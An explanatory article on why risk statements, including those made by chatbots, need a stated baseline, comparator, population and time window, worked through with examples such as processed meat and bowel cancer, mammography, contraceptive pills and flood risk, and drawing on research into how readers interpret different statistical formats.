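# Missing baselines and time horizons in risk statements made by language models

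## What a complete risk statement says

A risk statement is a sentence about how likely a bad outcome is, or about how something changes that likelihood. Three facts, called anchors, determine what it means: the situation used as the comparison, the period over which the outcome counts, and the group of people the probability refers to. (This is unrelated to "anchoring", the bias in which the first number a person sees pulls later guesses towards it.) A reader who isn't given an anchor has to guess it, so two readers can take the same statement to mean different risks.

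Chatbots run on language models, programs that write text one small piece at a time. Developers first train a model on a vast amount of text until it predicts well which piece comes next. They then usually train it on human preferences. People choose between pairs of answers, a second program called a preference model learns to predict those choices, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers that the preference model scores highly.

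A chatbot asked about bacon will typically give an answer like "Processed meat raises your risk of bowel cancer." This is true, but it leaves out most of what a person needs to decide whether to eat bacon. It doesn't give the baseline risk of bowel cancer, how much the meat increases it, or how much meat that increase assumes. It also doesn't specify whether the comparison is with eating none or eating less, or whether the extra risk applies over ten years or a whole life. The word "your" makes the risk sound personal, although the evidence comes from large groups of people who may differ from the reader in age, sex and country.

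### The parts and the arithmetic

A complete risk statement has five parts. The outcome is the event that counts as the harm. Getting bowel cancer and dying of it, for example, are different outcomes, since 52.9% of patients in England survive for ten years or more, according to Cancer Research UK's *Bowel cancer statistics*. The population, which statisticians also call the reference class, is the group of people or cases the probability refers to. The time window is the period over which the outcome counts, such as ten years or a lifetime. The comparator is the situation against which the risk is higher or lower. For a drug, that usually means not taking it, but for a food it could mean eating none, eating less, or eating what people eat now. The last part is the size of the risk, given as a number or a word such as "rare" or "high".

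The number can take three forms:

- Absolute risk is the probability of the outcome in a stated group over a stated period. It equals the number of people who get the outcome divided by the number of people in the group.
- Relative risk is the risk in one group divided by the risk in another.
- Risk difference is the risk in one group minus the risk in another.

Write R₁ for the absolute risk among people who eat the meat, and R₀ for the absolute risk in the comparator situation, which is the baseline risk. Then:

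Relative risk: RR = R₁ ÷ R₀

Risk difference: RD = R₁ − R₀ = R₀ × (RR − 1)

A percentage increase in risk is of little use by itself. "A 20% higher risk" means a relative risk of 1.2. On a baseline of 1 in 10, that adds 2 cases per 100 people. On a baseline of 1 in 100,000, it adds 2 cases per million. Calculating the risk difference from the relative risk therefore requires the baseline risk, which is defined only for a specific population and time period.

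### Filling in the sentence

In October 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, the cancer agency of the World Health Organization (WHO), announced the figure that most later articles repeat. Each 50 gram portion of processed meat eaten daily, IARC (2015) reported, increases the risk of colorectal cancer (another name for bowel cancer) by 18%. That is a relative risk of 1.18. The baseline came from statisticians commenting for journalists in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to IARC classification of processed meat as "carcinogenic to humans"*. David Spiegelhalter of Cambridge put the lifetime risk at around 6 in 100, and Kevin McConway of the Open University gave the same figure for the UK. Since 6 × 1.18 is 7.08, the chatbot's sentence becomes:

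> Of every 100 people in the UK, about 6 get bowel cancer at some point in their lives. If all 100 ate an extra 50 grams of processed meat (about three rashers of bacon) every day, about 7 would.

McConway did the same calculation and then described the result as "only one more death", when it was one more diagnosis. Even a professional statistician writing to put a risk in perspective can switch from one outcome to another between two sentences.

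More direct sources support both inputs, with some qualifications. The 18% matches a meta-analysis, *Red and Processed Meat and Colorectal Cancer Incidence* (Chan, Lau and colleagues, 2011), which pooled the results of nine studies that had followed people over time. It found a relative risk of 1.18 for each additional 50 grams a day, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.10 to 1.28. With a baseline of 6 in 100, that interval corresponds to about 6.6 to 7.7 cases per 100. Four of the nine studies were European and four North American, so the ratio describes those populations better than, say, people in India or Nigeria. Applying it to a lifetime also assumes that the ratio stays the same at every age.

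The 6 in 100 is now slightly high for half the population. Cancer Research UK gives a lifetime risk of 1 in 17 for males and 1 in 20 for females born in 1961, or 5.9 and 5.0 per 100. An 18% increase would bring these to about 6.9 and 5.9. (That borrows the pooled ratio for both sexes. Chan and colleagues had too few single-sex studies to pin down a separate ratio for either.)

Newer research has produced estimates above and below 18%, but none has become the settled replacement. *Association between red and processed meat consumption and colorectal cancer risk*, which pooled 60 studies, found a 21% increase, measured as a hazard ratio, which is similar to relative risk but compares how fast cases occur. A deliberately conservative analysis, *Health effects associated with consumption of processed meat* (2025), found a much smaller increase, which *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic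 risk* reports as 7% for intakes of up to 57 grams a day compared with none. A 7% increase would raise 6 cases to 6.4. Because the baseline and time horizon are stated, a reader can see that the disagreement is between about 0.4 and 1.3 extra cases per 100 people over a lifetime.

The baseline of six in 100 is an average that includes people who already eat bacon every day, so it is slightly higher than the risk for people who eat none. English and Slevin (2015), in *How to interpret IARC findings on red and processed meat*, corrected for this in Australia, where the average risk of a diagnosis by the age of 85 was 8.2%. They assumed that a quarter of Australians eat 50 grams a day and the rest eat none. If R₀ is the risk for people who eat none, the average is R₀ × (0.75 + 0.25 × 1.18), or 1.045 × R₀. That gives a risk of about 7.9% for people who eat none and 9.3% for those who eat 50 grams.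 Under the same assumption, the UK figures change from "6 to 7" to roughly "5.7 to 6.8". The correction is small because the relative risk is small. English and Slevin call the calculation naive because it treats meat-eaters and others as alike in every other way that affects bowel cancer, but they still think it is less likely to mislead than a relative risk alone.

A fourth complete statement comes from a study of half a million UK adults, published in 2020. *Bacon, sandwich ham and salami* (Patrick and Johnson, 2019, updated 2024) reports that people who ate 79 grams of red and processed meat a day had a 32% higher risk than people who ate less than 11 grams. It also reports that, over almost seven years, there were 45 cases per 10,000 people in the group that ate less meat and 14 more per 10,000 in the group that ate more.

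| Source | Who, and over what period | Comparator | Cases per 1,000: comparator, then more meat | Relative increase | Extra cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science Media Centre | People in the UK, lifetime | Present average diet | 60, then 71 | 18% | 11 |
| English and Slevin | Australians, to age 85 | No processed meat | 79, then 93 | 18% | 14 |
| English and Slevin | Australians, to age 65 | No processed meat | 29, then 34 | 18% | 5 |
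| Patrick and Johnson | UK adults in one study, almost seven years | Under 11 g of red and processed meat a day | 4.5, then 5.9 | 32% | 1.4 |

The row with the largest percentage has the fewest extra cases. The diets in the last row differ from those in the others, so the table doesn't rank foods by danger. But a reader who saw only "18%" and "32%" would probably have put them in the wrong order of importance, mostly because of the seven-year window. All four rows are consistent with the statement "processed meat raises your risk of bowel cancer".

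### Wrong numbers, misplaced confidence and missing anchors

A risk statement can go wrong in three ways that people easily run together.

A risk statement can contain a wrong number. "If you eat processed meat every day, you have an 18% chance of bowel cancer" is far from true, since the lifetime risk in the UK is about 7%. English and Slevin expected many readers of the 2015 announcement to mistake the relative increase for an absolute risk in this way.

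A risk statement can express more or less confidence than the evidence supports. "Red meat definitely causes bowel cancer" is too strong, because IARC classed red meat, as opposed to processed meat, as "probably carcinogenic" and described the evidence in humans as limited. Researchers call a speaker well calibrated when their wording is as confident as they have grounds to be. For language models, *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) describes one version of calibration as a match between a model's internal certainty and the assertiveness of its language.

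A risk statement can also be true and express the right level of confidence, yet lack an anchor to show how large the risk is. Cancer Research UK's *Diet and cancer* says that the charity is as sure of the link between processed meat and bowel cancer as it is of other proven causes such as tobacco, and that "the less you eat of it the lower your risk". The evidence justifies that certainty, but both claims would be just as true if a daily bacon sandwich raised the lifetime risk from 6 in 100 to 60 in 100.

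Wrong numbers, misplaced confidence and missing anchors need different repairs. Checking a figure against its source fixes a wrong number, and changing "definitely" to "probably" fixes misplaced confidence. Neither repair supplies a missing anchor, such as a baseline or time horizon. "Processed meat may raise your risk" gives no more information about the size of the increase than "processed meat raises your risk". A statement can also have every anchor and still be wrong, as in "of 100 people in the UK, 6 get bowel cancer in their lifetime, and 40 would if they all ate bacon daily".

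A test for one fault can therefore miss another. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave nine language models simulated probabilities and had them choose from seven phrases, ranging from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The study's calibration score measures whether stronger phrases go with higher numbers, so a model could get a perfect score without ever mentioning a comparator or a time window.

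### Hazard and risk

The 2015 announcement about meat also caused trouble over the difference between a hazard and a risk. A hazard is something that can cause harm, and risk is how likely that harm is for a given amount of exposure. WHO's *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat* (2026) calls the two inquiries "hazard assessment" and "risk characterization", and places the cancer agency's categories under the first. The agency put processed meat in Group 1, its category for things it is convinced cause cancer in humans, which also includes tobacco and asbestos.

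Patrick and Johnson illustrate the point with banana skins and cars. Both definitely cause accidents, so a hazard classification would put them in the same category, though cars do far more damage. McConway's figures in the Science Media Centre collection show a similar difference between the cancer risks of smoking and processed meat. About 1 in 100 lifelong non-smokers in the UK get lung cancer, compared with more than 20 in 100 people who smoke a pack a day. For processed meat and bowel cancer, the corresponding change is from 6 to 7 in 100.

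Some press coverage presented the categories as a ranking of danger. Scientific American's website ran a Reuters report under the headline *Processed Meats Pose Same Cancer Risk as Smoking, Asbestos* (Trompiz, 2015). The report itself was accurate and quoted the agency's Kurt Straif on how small the risk to an individual is. But the headline presented a grade of confidence in the evidence, which is convincing for both meat and tobacco, as a comparison of the size of the risks.

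Supermarkets lost £3 million in sales of bacon and sausages over the next two weeks, according to The Independent's *Processed meat and cancer link eats £3m in sausage and bacon sales*. Within days WHO clarified that the review "does not ask people to stop eating processed meats", as quoted in AFP's *WHO says cancer report not calling for people to give up meat* (2015). Cerda-Mardini and colleagues blame the alarm largely on a failure to distinguish clearly between hazard and magnitude. That seems right but incomplete. IARC's press release also gave the 18% and Straif's assurance that the individual risk "remains small" without a baseline or time window, so a worried reader could not work out what "small" meant.

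Straif added that the effect on cancer worldwide matters for public health because so many people eat processed meat, which is consistent with a small risk to each person. Cancer Research UK attributes 13% of UK bowel cancer cases to processed meat, or about 5,700 of roughly 44,100 new cases a year.

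## The missing comparator

Without a baseline, "twice the risk" can mean one extra case per 10,000 people (a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000) or 1,000 extra cases (a rise from 1 in 10 to 2 in 10).

In 1995 the UK's medicines safety committee warned that third-generation contraceptive pills doubled the risk of life-threatening blood clots. *Communicating Relative Risk Changes with Baseline Risk* (Bodemer, Meder and Gigerenzer, 2014) puts the risk at about 1 in 7,000 for women on the older, second-generation pills and 2 in 7,000 for women on the newer ones. The doubling was relative to the older pills. A woman who took it to mean twice the risk of taking no pill had the wrong comparator, even if she knew the size of the ratio.

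### One fewer death in 1,000

Two true statements about breast cancer screening can sound very different: mammography cuts the risk of dying from breast cancer by 25%, and it means one fewer woman in 1,000 dies of the disease. Brown and de Barra (2023) point out in *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* that both statements come from the same data. For both to be true, the baseline must be 4 deaths per 1,000 women, falling to 3.

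Bodemer and colleagues use slightly different figures for women aged 50 and over. About 5 in 1,000 die of breast cancer within ten years without screening, and 4 in 1,000 with it. That is still one fewer death per 1,000, but it is now a 20% reduction, because the baseline is one death higher. The percentage also depends on which group serves as the comparator. Starting screening takes the risk from 5 to 4, a fall of 20%. Giving it up takes the risk from 4 to 5, a rise of 25%. The risk difference is one death per 1,000 in either direction. (Even that figure is rounded up. The review of trials behind it estimated half a death per 1,000 across all the studies.)

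The same effect can be expressed as a number needed to treat, which is how many people must have a treatment for one of them to avoid the outcome. It equals 1 divided by the absolute risk reduction, so for mammography it is 1 ÷ 0.001, or 1,000 women. *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a 2011 review from Cochrane, an international network that evaluates medical evidence, gives the example of an osteoporosis drug. Over three years, 10% of untreated people broke a hip, compared with 5% of people who took the drug daily. The relative reduction is 50%, the absolute reduction is 5 percentage points, and the number needed to treat is 20.

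| Change | Risk per 1,000: before, then after | Relative change | Absolute change per 1,000 | People per case avoided or caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the osteoporosis drug (hip fracture, three years) | 100, then 50 | 50% lower | 50 fewer | 20 |
| Having mammograms (death from breast cancer, ten years) | 5, then 4 | 20% lower | 1 fewer | 1,000 |
| Switching from the older pill to the newer one (blood clots) | 0.14, then 0.29 | 100% higher | 0.14 more | 7,000 |

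The pill has the largest percentage and by far the smallest effect. (Bodemer and colleagues give no period for the pill figures, so that row still lacks an anchor.)

Reporting benefits and harms in different formats can tilt a decision. Brown and de Barra call this mismatched reporting and give the example of advice from the US Preventive Services Task Force on sigmoidoscopy, an examination of the lower bowel. The advice gave the benefit as a 59% reduction in the risk of death and the harm as a perforation in roughly 1 of every 1,000 to 10,000 examinations. A reader can't weigh these against each other, because the first is a relative change and the second is an absolute rate. The same mismatch can occur with mammography. "It cuts breast cancer deaths by 20%, and 5 in 1,000 women are overtreated" makes screening sound like an easy choice. The choice sounds harder when the benefit is given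 in the same format as the harm, as in "It prevents 1 death per 1,000 women, and 5 in 1,000 are overtreated." Both versions use figures that Bodemer and colleagues print.

### Higher than whose risk?

"Higher risk" can mean higher than the same person's risk without the exposure, or higher than the average person's risk. A chatbot that writes "Your smoking history puts you at higher risk of lung cancer" leaves the reader to decide which comparator applies.

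The chatbot's sentence can be true with one comparator and false with the other. McConway's lung cancer risks are 1 in 100 for lifelong non-smokers and, rounded down, 20 in 100 for pack-a-day smokers. If one person in ten smokes a pack a day and almost everyone else has never smoked, the average risk is about 2.9 in 100 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20). A woman who smoked for a few years in her twenties might have a risk of 2 in 100 (an invented figure). That is double what her risk would have been if she had never smoked, but about a third lower than the average person's.

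*Unrealistic comparative optimism*, a paper about why people rate their own risks as below average, notes that the average person's cancer risk averages over smokers and non-smokers. Non-smokers therefore have a reason to expect a below-average risk of lung cancer, but a non-smoker with other risk factors may still be above the average. For her, "not smoking lowers your risk" and "your risk is higher than average" would both be true.

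The choice of comparator matters more when the exposure is common and its effect is strong. For processed meat, as English and Slevin's correction showed, swapping one comparator for the other barely changes the answer. In the smoking example, the average risk is 2.9 times the non-smoker's, so a writer needs to say which comparator they are using.

### What readers do with a bare ratio

Readers who don't get a baseline seem to assume one that is too high. Bodemer and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment by Natter and Berry in which people without the baseline overestimated both the baseline and the risk after treatment. In a related study of a drug's side effect, Berry and colleagues found that people without the baseline strongly overestimated the risk, especially when the increase was stated in relative terms. Giving people the baseline brought their estimates closer to the truth, although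 they still overestimated the increase.

The format also changes how impressive an effect looks. Cochrane reviewers pooled 83 comparisons from 35 studies in which health professionals or members of the public saw the same information in different statistical forms. They used the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In the table, a positive number favours the format named first, and brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

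| Formats compared | Better understood | Seen as a larger effect | More persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reduction v. absolute reduction | 0.02 (−0.39 to 0.43) | 0.41 (0.03 to 0.79) | 0.66 (0.51 to 0.81) |
| Relative reduction v. number needed to treat | 0.73 (0.43 to 1.04) | 1.15 (0.80 to 1.50) | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.80) |
| Absolute reduction v. number needed to treat | 0.42 (0.12 to 0.71) | 0.79 (0.43 to 1.15) | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.15) |

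A difference of 0.66 in persuasiveness roughly means that a random person who saw the relative reduction would be more persuaded than a random person who saw the absolute reduction about 68% of the time, compared with 50% if the format made no difference. Professionals were no less susceptible than the public. The studies measured people's opinions and intentions but not their later actions.

The estimated difference in understanding is close to zero, but its interval is wide enough to include a moderate difference in either direction. These studies therefore don't support the common claim that people understand absolute reductions better than relative ones. There is better support for the criticism that the relative form makes the same effect look larger.

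Readers understood the number needed to treat poorly, even though it contains the same information as the absolute reduction. "Twenty people must take this drug for one to avoid a fracture" requires the reader to think about a group and then work back to one person. An instruction to state absolute effects would permit this format, so it would have to specify which absolute format to use.

Newer reviews mostly agree. In *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025) reviewed 101 studies with lay audiences and graded each conclusion by the credibility and consistency of its supporting findings. They rated the evidence as strong that relative reductions strengthen people's intentions to act more than absolute risks do. Of 17 findings, 14 showed this effect and 3 showed no significant difference. They also found strong evidence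 that people are less inclined to act on a number needed to treat than on more familiar formats.

In one result from that review, people who saw the risks with and without treatment as a pair of percentages judged the treatment more effective when researchers also gave them the relative reduction, which they could have calculated from the pair. This complicates the obvious remedy of supplying the comparator. "It halves your risk, from 10% to 5%" includes the comparator, but is likely to impress readers more than "it lowers your risk from 10% to 5%".

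The companion review on comprehension, *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, by Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), found weak evidence that people are better at picking the most effective of several treatments when they see relative reductions. That makes sense if the treatments act on the same baseline, because the larger percentage then always means more cases avoided. When the baselines differ, the larger percentage can mean fewer cases avoided. Halving a risk of 1 in 1,000 avoids half a case per 1,000 people, while cutting a risk of 1 in 10 by 10% avoids ten.

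All of these studies concern health, so they leave open whether readers treat, say, financial or travel risks in the same way.

### Supplying the baseline is not enough

The natural way to fix a risk statement that lacks a baseline is to add one and leave the rest of the sentence alone. Bodemer and colleagues tested this fix in four online experiments with 1,234 adults in the United States. Participants read about a new drug for people with diabetes that changed their risk of heart disease by a stated percentage. They also read the baseline risk, given as either "30%" or "300 of 1,000", and then chose the risk among people who took the drug.

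In the first pair of experiments, the change was 20% and participants chose between two answers. For a reduction, the right answer was 24% (a fifth off 30%), and the wrong one was 10% (30 minus 20). When the baseline was a percentage, 54% of participants chose correctly, barely more than guessing would produce, compared with 85% when it was a frequency. For an increase, the shares were 62% and 77%, respectively.

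The second pair of experiments offered five answers, to find out what people who got it wrong had in mind. These are the results for a 20% change:

| Stated change | Baseline shown as | Chose correctly | Added or subtracted 20 points | Took 20% as the risk on the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% reduction | 30% | 40% | 40% | 12% |
| 20% reduction | 300 of 1,000 | 63% | 10% | 17% |
| 20% increase | 30% | 33% | 39% | 22% |
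| 20% increase | 300 of 1,000 | 57% | 19% | 18% |

The most common mistake was to subtract the change from the baseline, which looks reasonable when both are percentages. People are less likely to subtract when they read "300 of 1,000 people, reduced by 20%", because the two numbers are in different units. Bodemer and colleagues checked this by using changes for which subtraction or addition gives an impossible answer, such as a 40% reduction from a baseline of 30%. The format of the baseline then made no significant difference, and between 56% and 68% of people answered correctly.

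The last column in the table shows a different misunderstanding, which frequencies did little to correct. These participants ignored the baseline and took the percentage change to be the risk itself. Bodemer and colleagues suggest that some people don't realise that a "reduction" compares two groups, so they don't see how an extra number relates to it.

The participants were young and good with numbers, scoring a median of 10 out of 11 on a numeracy test, so the general public might well do worse. On the other hand, the scenario was hypothetical and the baseline was high. With a baseline of 5 in 1,000, a reader who tried to subtract 20 percentage points would immediately notice the mistake. Earlier studies that asked people to work out the answer themselves had worse results. In one, about two-thirds of participants got the risk wrong even when given the baseline, and in another only about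 a fifth got it right.

Bodemer and colleagues conclude that it is best to give the risk in both groups, for example 5 in 1,000 without screening and 4 in 1,000 with it, and to leave out the percentage change. Benda and colleagues support this format with strong evidence that people find it easier to calculate differences from rates per 100 or 1,000 than from percentages or "1 in X" figures. But they advise against making readers do the calculation at all. They also report one large, credible study in which people answered questions about differences more accurately from percentages, so this format is not best for every purpose.

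### Other people as a yardstick

A reader who is told an absolute risk, such as a 2% chance of dying, may still not know whether it is high. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021) tested whether it helps to show other people's risks alongside. Their UK surveys in June and July 2020 concerned the chance of dying after catching the virus. Every participant who rated a risk saw an absolute figure, so the experiments tested adding context to a number, not what happens when "higher risk" has no comparator at all.

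In one experiment, 700 people rated five risks, from 0.1% to 20%, on a slider from "very low risk" to "very high risk". Some saw only the number, while others also saw illustrative risks for men without health problems: 12% at age 85, 1.7% at 75 and below 0.5% under 55. Two other groups instead read a description of the person at risk.

Without context, people rated a frequency such as "120 in 1,000" as a higher risk than the equivalent percentage. Context shrank that gap, which suggests that a number's format influences readers less when they have something to compare the number with. But the description of the person could also outweigh the number. When Freeman and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two, participants rated a 0.1% risk for an 85-year-old man with diabetes and a heart condition as higher than a 20% risk for a healthy 30-year-old man. They apparently judged the risk from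 the description and disregarded the 200-fold difference in the figures. Some may not have believed the figures, which were implausible.

In a second experiment, the same participants saw a 2% risk on a visual scale, with or without the risks of average people aged 50, 70 and 85. Adding these comparisons slightly lowered people's estimates of the risk, by 0.22 of a standard deviation, and didn't measurably change how worried they would be. The effect was borderline because the overall test across the formats narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. A third version, which showed where the risk fell in the whole UK population, was harder to understand than either of the others.

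The largest experiment, with 2,500 people, compared scales without a comparator to scales that added either age groups or the risk of dying from seasonal flu. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, none of the differences they had planned to test between formats was significant. Participants still ranked the scale with age groups first. On this evidence, people like being able to compare themselves with others, but the comparison does little to help them understand the risk.

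One comparator proposed in interviews was a person "like them but without health conditions", which is the closest of the options to the same person without the exposure. Seven of the eight people who discussed such hypothetical comparisons found them confusing or said that they raised more questions than they answered. Eight people is very few, but a writer who uses this comparator should probably spell it out ("if you didn't have diabetes, your risk would be about…") rather than rely on a label.

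### Do comparisons steer people?

Freeman and colleagues think it is hard, and perhaps impossible, to choose context that informs people without also persuading them. This objection applies most strongly to comparisons with the average person. *Adherence of Internet-Based Cancer Risk Assessment Tools to Best Practices* gives the usual argument for such comparisons, that a 5% chance of breast cancer over five years may mean little to a woman until she learns that it is above average. It also warns that people who hear only that they are below average may lose the motivation to take preventive steps.

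Benda and colleagues found conflicting evidence on the effects of comparing a person's risk with the average. In one highly credible study, people attached more importance to a drug's effectiveness when they believed their risk was above average than when they believed it was below, although their actual risk was the same. In another study, adding the average person's risk to a chart about exercise made no difference.

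If the first result is right, the comparison influenced people for a poor reason. A drug that lowers a woman's risk from 6% to 3% prevents three cases per 100 women like her, whether the average risk is 2% or 12%. The average risk can matter for other questions, such as whether advice written for the general public fits her or whether something unusual about her needs investigating.

The same complaint is much weaker when the comparator is the reader's own risk without the drug. A person deciding whether to take the drug needs to compare that risk with their risk on it. Leaving it out still influences readers, because they guess a baseline, usually one that is too high, and a relative reduction given alone persuades them more than the absolute figures do.

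Even a complete statement can influence how people see a risk. Benda and colleagues rate the evidence as moderate that people worry less about a side effect when they read "10 in 100, plus 3 more" than when they read "10 in 100 without the drug, 13 in 100 with it", though both versions give the same comparator and the same risks. No format in these studies is free of such effects, which is a good reason to use the same format for benefits and harms, so that any effect it has applies to both.

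Freeman and colleagues asked 2,500 people whether a national COVID-19 risk tool should simply inform people or try to change their behaviour, and 63% leaned towards persuasion. Most of that group wanted the tool to make people more cautious by showing that someone at low risk could still pass the virus on. That reason applies to an infection, where other people bear part of the risk, but it hardly applies to a woman deciding whether to have a mammogram.

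## The missing time window

A statement that gives the risk both with and without a drug is still incomplete if it leaves out the period the risk covers. *Adherence of Internet-Based Cancer Risk Assessment Tools to Best Practices* gives the example of a 7% risk of breast cancer, which is high over the next five years but low over a lifetime. Spread evenly, 7% over five years is about 1.4% a year, roughly twelve times the 0.12% a year that results from spreading 7% over 60 years of adult life. Of the 39 online cancer risk calculators the paper examined, 22 showed users which period their result covered.

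Claims about death need a time window most of all, because everyone's lifetime risk of dying is 100%. "This drug lowers your risk of dying" can only mean that fewer people die within some period, or that fewer die of a particular cause.

### How risk builds up

Suppose a house has a 1% chance of flooding each year, and a flood in one year has no bearing on the next. The chance that it stays dry for one year is 0.99, for two years 0.99 × 0.99, and for 30 years 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74. The chance of at least one flood during a 30-year mortgage is therefore about 26%. For a yearly risk p and a period of n years:

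Cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Adding up the yearly risks would give 30%, which is too high because it counts a house that floods twice as two houses. The error is small when the total is small, but over 100 years the sum would be 100%, when the true risk of a flood is 63%.

| Yearly risk | Over 10 years | Over 30 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 26% | 63% |
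| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |

A flood with a 1% chance of happening in any year is also called a "100-year flood" because such floods are 100 years apart on average. A homeowner who saw one last spring could easily take the name to mean that the next is a century away. *The Effects of “Time” and “Probability” Formats on Risk Perception and Decision‐Making* (2026) compares the two wordings for long-term hazards, including typhoons and dangerous jobs.

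The n in the formula can also be the number of occasions. If the chance of dying on a single car journey were 1 in 5 million (an invented figure), a person who made 50,000 journeys would have about a 1% chance of dying on one of them. The statement "Driving is very low risk" could refer to either number.

### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that the yearly risk stays constant, which is rarely true of disease. In English and Slevin's Australian figures for people who eat no processed meat, about 29 in 1,000 get bowel cancer by age 65. Extending that average rate to age 85 would give about 38 in 1,000, but their figure is 79, because most cases occur late in life. When the risk changes from year to year, the calculation needs a separate probability for each year: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

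People may also die of something else first. Suppose that each year 1% of the people still alive and well get a disease, and another 3% die of other causes. After 30 years, about 18% of the original group will have had the disease. The simple formula gives 26%, which is the risk if nobody died of anything else. If a chatbot used it to turn an 80-year-old's yearly risk into a 30-year risk, most of the years it counted would come after the person's death.

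A third problem arises when an average covers people with different risks. If half of a group has a yearly risk of 2% and the other half has none, the average is 1%, but only about 23% of the group will have the outcome within 30 years, compared with about 26% if everyone's yearly risk were 1%. The total is lower because everyone who has the outcome comes from the half at risk, so the average risk among the remaining people falls each year.

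### Cases that test the idea

Some risk statements seem to need no time window. "About 2 in 100 patients get a wound infection after this operation" is clear enough because nearly all such infections appear within weeks, so counting for three months instead of one would barely change the number. This suggests that a writer can leave the window out if every reasonable choice gives about the same figure. "About 2 in 100 patients need the operation again" does need a window, because repeat operations can come years later. *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids*, by Bonner, Trevena and colleagues, gives the example of repeat heart bypass surgery, where a patient might see the risk at both five and ten years.

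A one-off exposure with delayed harm involves two lengths of time, and a writer can easily give one in place of the other. A dose of radiation may take seconds, while a cancer it causes may take decades to appear. "The extra risk per scan" identifies the exposure but not the period afterwards in which cases are counted. The extra risk may be close to zero over the first two years, with most of it appearing within 40. The 40-year figure matters less to an 80-year-old than to a 20-year-old, who is more likely to live that long.

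For a drug that people take indefinitely, a yearly rate is often the most natural choice. Bonner and colleagues suggest this format for outcomes whose rate is probably constant, such as pregnancy with a particular method of birth control. But yearly rates can mislead readers when they appear beside totals for longer periods. Suppose a drug lowers the ten-year risk of a heart attack from 15% to 10%, and 1% of users a year develop muscle damage (invented figures). "It prevents 5 heart attacks per 100 people and causes muscle damage in 1 per 100" makes the benefit look five times as common as the harm. Over the same ten years, almost 10 in 100 users would develop muscle damage.

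Bonner and colleagues therefore recommend using the same period for every option and outcome. They suggest using five-year results for both outcomes if researchers followed one for five years and the other for ten. That isn't always possible for lifelong treatment. *Comparison of different long-term cardiovascular disease risk prediction horizons* acknowledges that longer treatment may increase the cumulative risk of side effects, such as diabetes associated with statins, but leaves that increase out of its model.

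"This investment is risky" specifies neither a time window nor an outcome, so adding a window alone doesn't settle its meaning. For example, suppose a fund's value follows a random walk, with returns averaging 5% a year and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 18 percentage points. The chance that an investor has less money than they started with is about 39% after one year and 11% after 20. But the chance that their investment falls at least a fifth below its starting value at some point rises from about 15% over one year to 48% over 20. These figures treat returns as continuously compounded and ignore inflation. A longer window raises the probability that something happens at least once, but it can lower the probability of being worse off on the final day.

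A forecast with no date has the same weakness in an extreme form. If the chance of a financial crisis is even 5% a year, the forecast "There will be another financial crisis" has a 40% chance of coming true within ten years and a 92% chance within fifty. It is almost no help to someone deciding what to do with their savings this year. No one can show that it was wrong, either, because the forecaster can always reply that the crisis hasn't come yet.

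A numerical forecast still needs a time window. "A 30% chance of a crisis" could mean 30% in the next year or 30% over ten years, which is about 3.5% a year. To check whether a forecaster is well calibrated, a researcher collects the events the forecaster gave a 30% chance and counts how many happened. Each event needs a deadline so the researcher can determine when to count it as not having happened.

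"Ever" can still be a useful time window if the risk fades. When a patient's yearly chance of relapse falls quickly towards zero, the total chance may level off at, say, 20%.

### Do readers notice the period?

Researchers have varied the time window in two ways. Some describe the same person's risk over different periods, so the percentage grows with the window. Others change the period but keep the percentage the same. Rating the risk higher for the longer window is reasonable in the first design, because the probability is higher, but would be a mistake in the second.

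The largest study used the first design. Navar, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Influence of Cardiovascular Risk Communication Tools and Presentation Formats on Patient Perceptions*, surveyed 2,708 patients from 140 US medical practices, with a median age of 67. Each patient rated three scenarios that described the same hypothetical person:

| Risk shown | Rated it high or very high | Very willing to take medication |
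|---|---|---|
| 50% risk of a cardiovascular event, lifetime | 70.1% | 77.9% |
| 15% risk of a cardiovascular event, ten years | 31.4% | 68.1% |
| 4% risk of cardiovascular death, ten years | 25.7% | 63.1% |

At a constant yearly rate, a 15% risk over ten years would take about 43 years to reach 50%, so the first two rows can describe the same person. The choice of window more than doubled the share of patients who called that person's risk high, but it affected their willingness to take medication much less. The study can't show whether patients allowed for the longer period or just reacted to the larger number.

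*Cardiovascular risk communication strategies in primary prevention* (Schulberg, Ferry and colleagues, 2022) describes a French experiment by Frileux and colleagues in which 150 volunteers read hypothetical risks over 5, 10, 15 or 20 years. It reports that the shorter periods produced stronger intentions to adopt preventive behaviour. If the experimenters paired the same percentages with each period, as the factorial design suggests, this was a sensible response, because a 10% risk over five years is more urgent than a 10% risk over 20. People can apparently use the time window when they are given it, at least when they judge several scenarios with different windows.

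Schulberg and colleagues also cite a UK study of 1,480 people by Fair and colleagues as evidence that lifetime risks cause more worry than ten-year risks. But the p-values they report for worry, disturbance and reassurance give this claim little support, since they range from 0.16 to 0.23, well above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

The best test with real patients is OptRisk, a randomised trial in general practices around Marburg in Germany, reported in *Time-to-event versus ten-year-absolute-risk in cardiovascular risk prevention* (Adarkwah, Jegan and colleagues, 2016). In the trial, 32 GPs discussed risk with 304 of their patients, showing each patient their own risk on one of two displays. One showed 100 faces and the number of people with the same risk profile who would have a heart attack or stroke within ten years. The other showed a timeline and the average time until such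 an event, for example eight years for a 62-year-old man.

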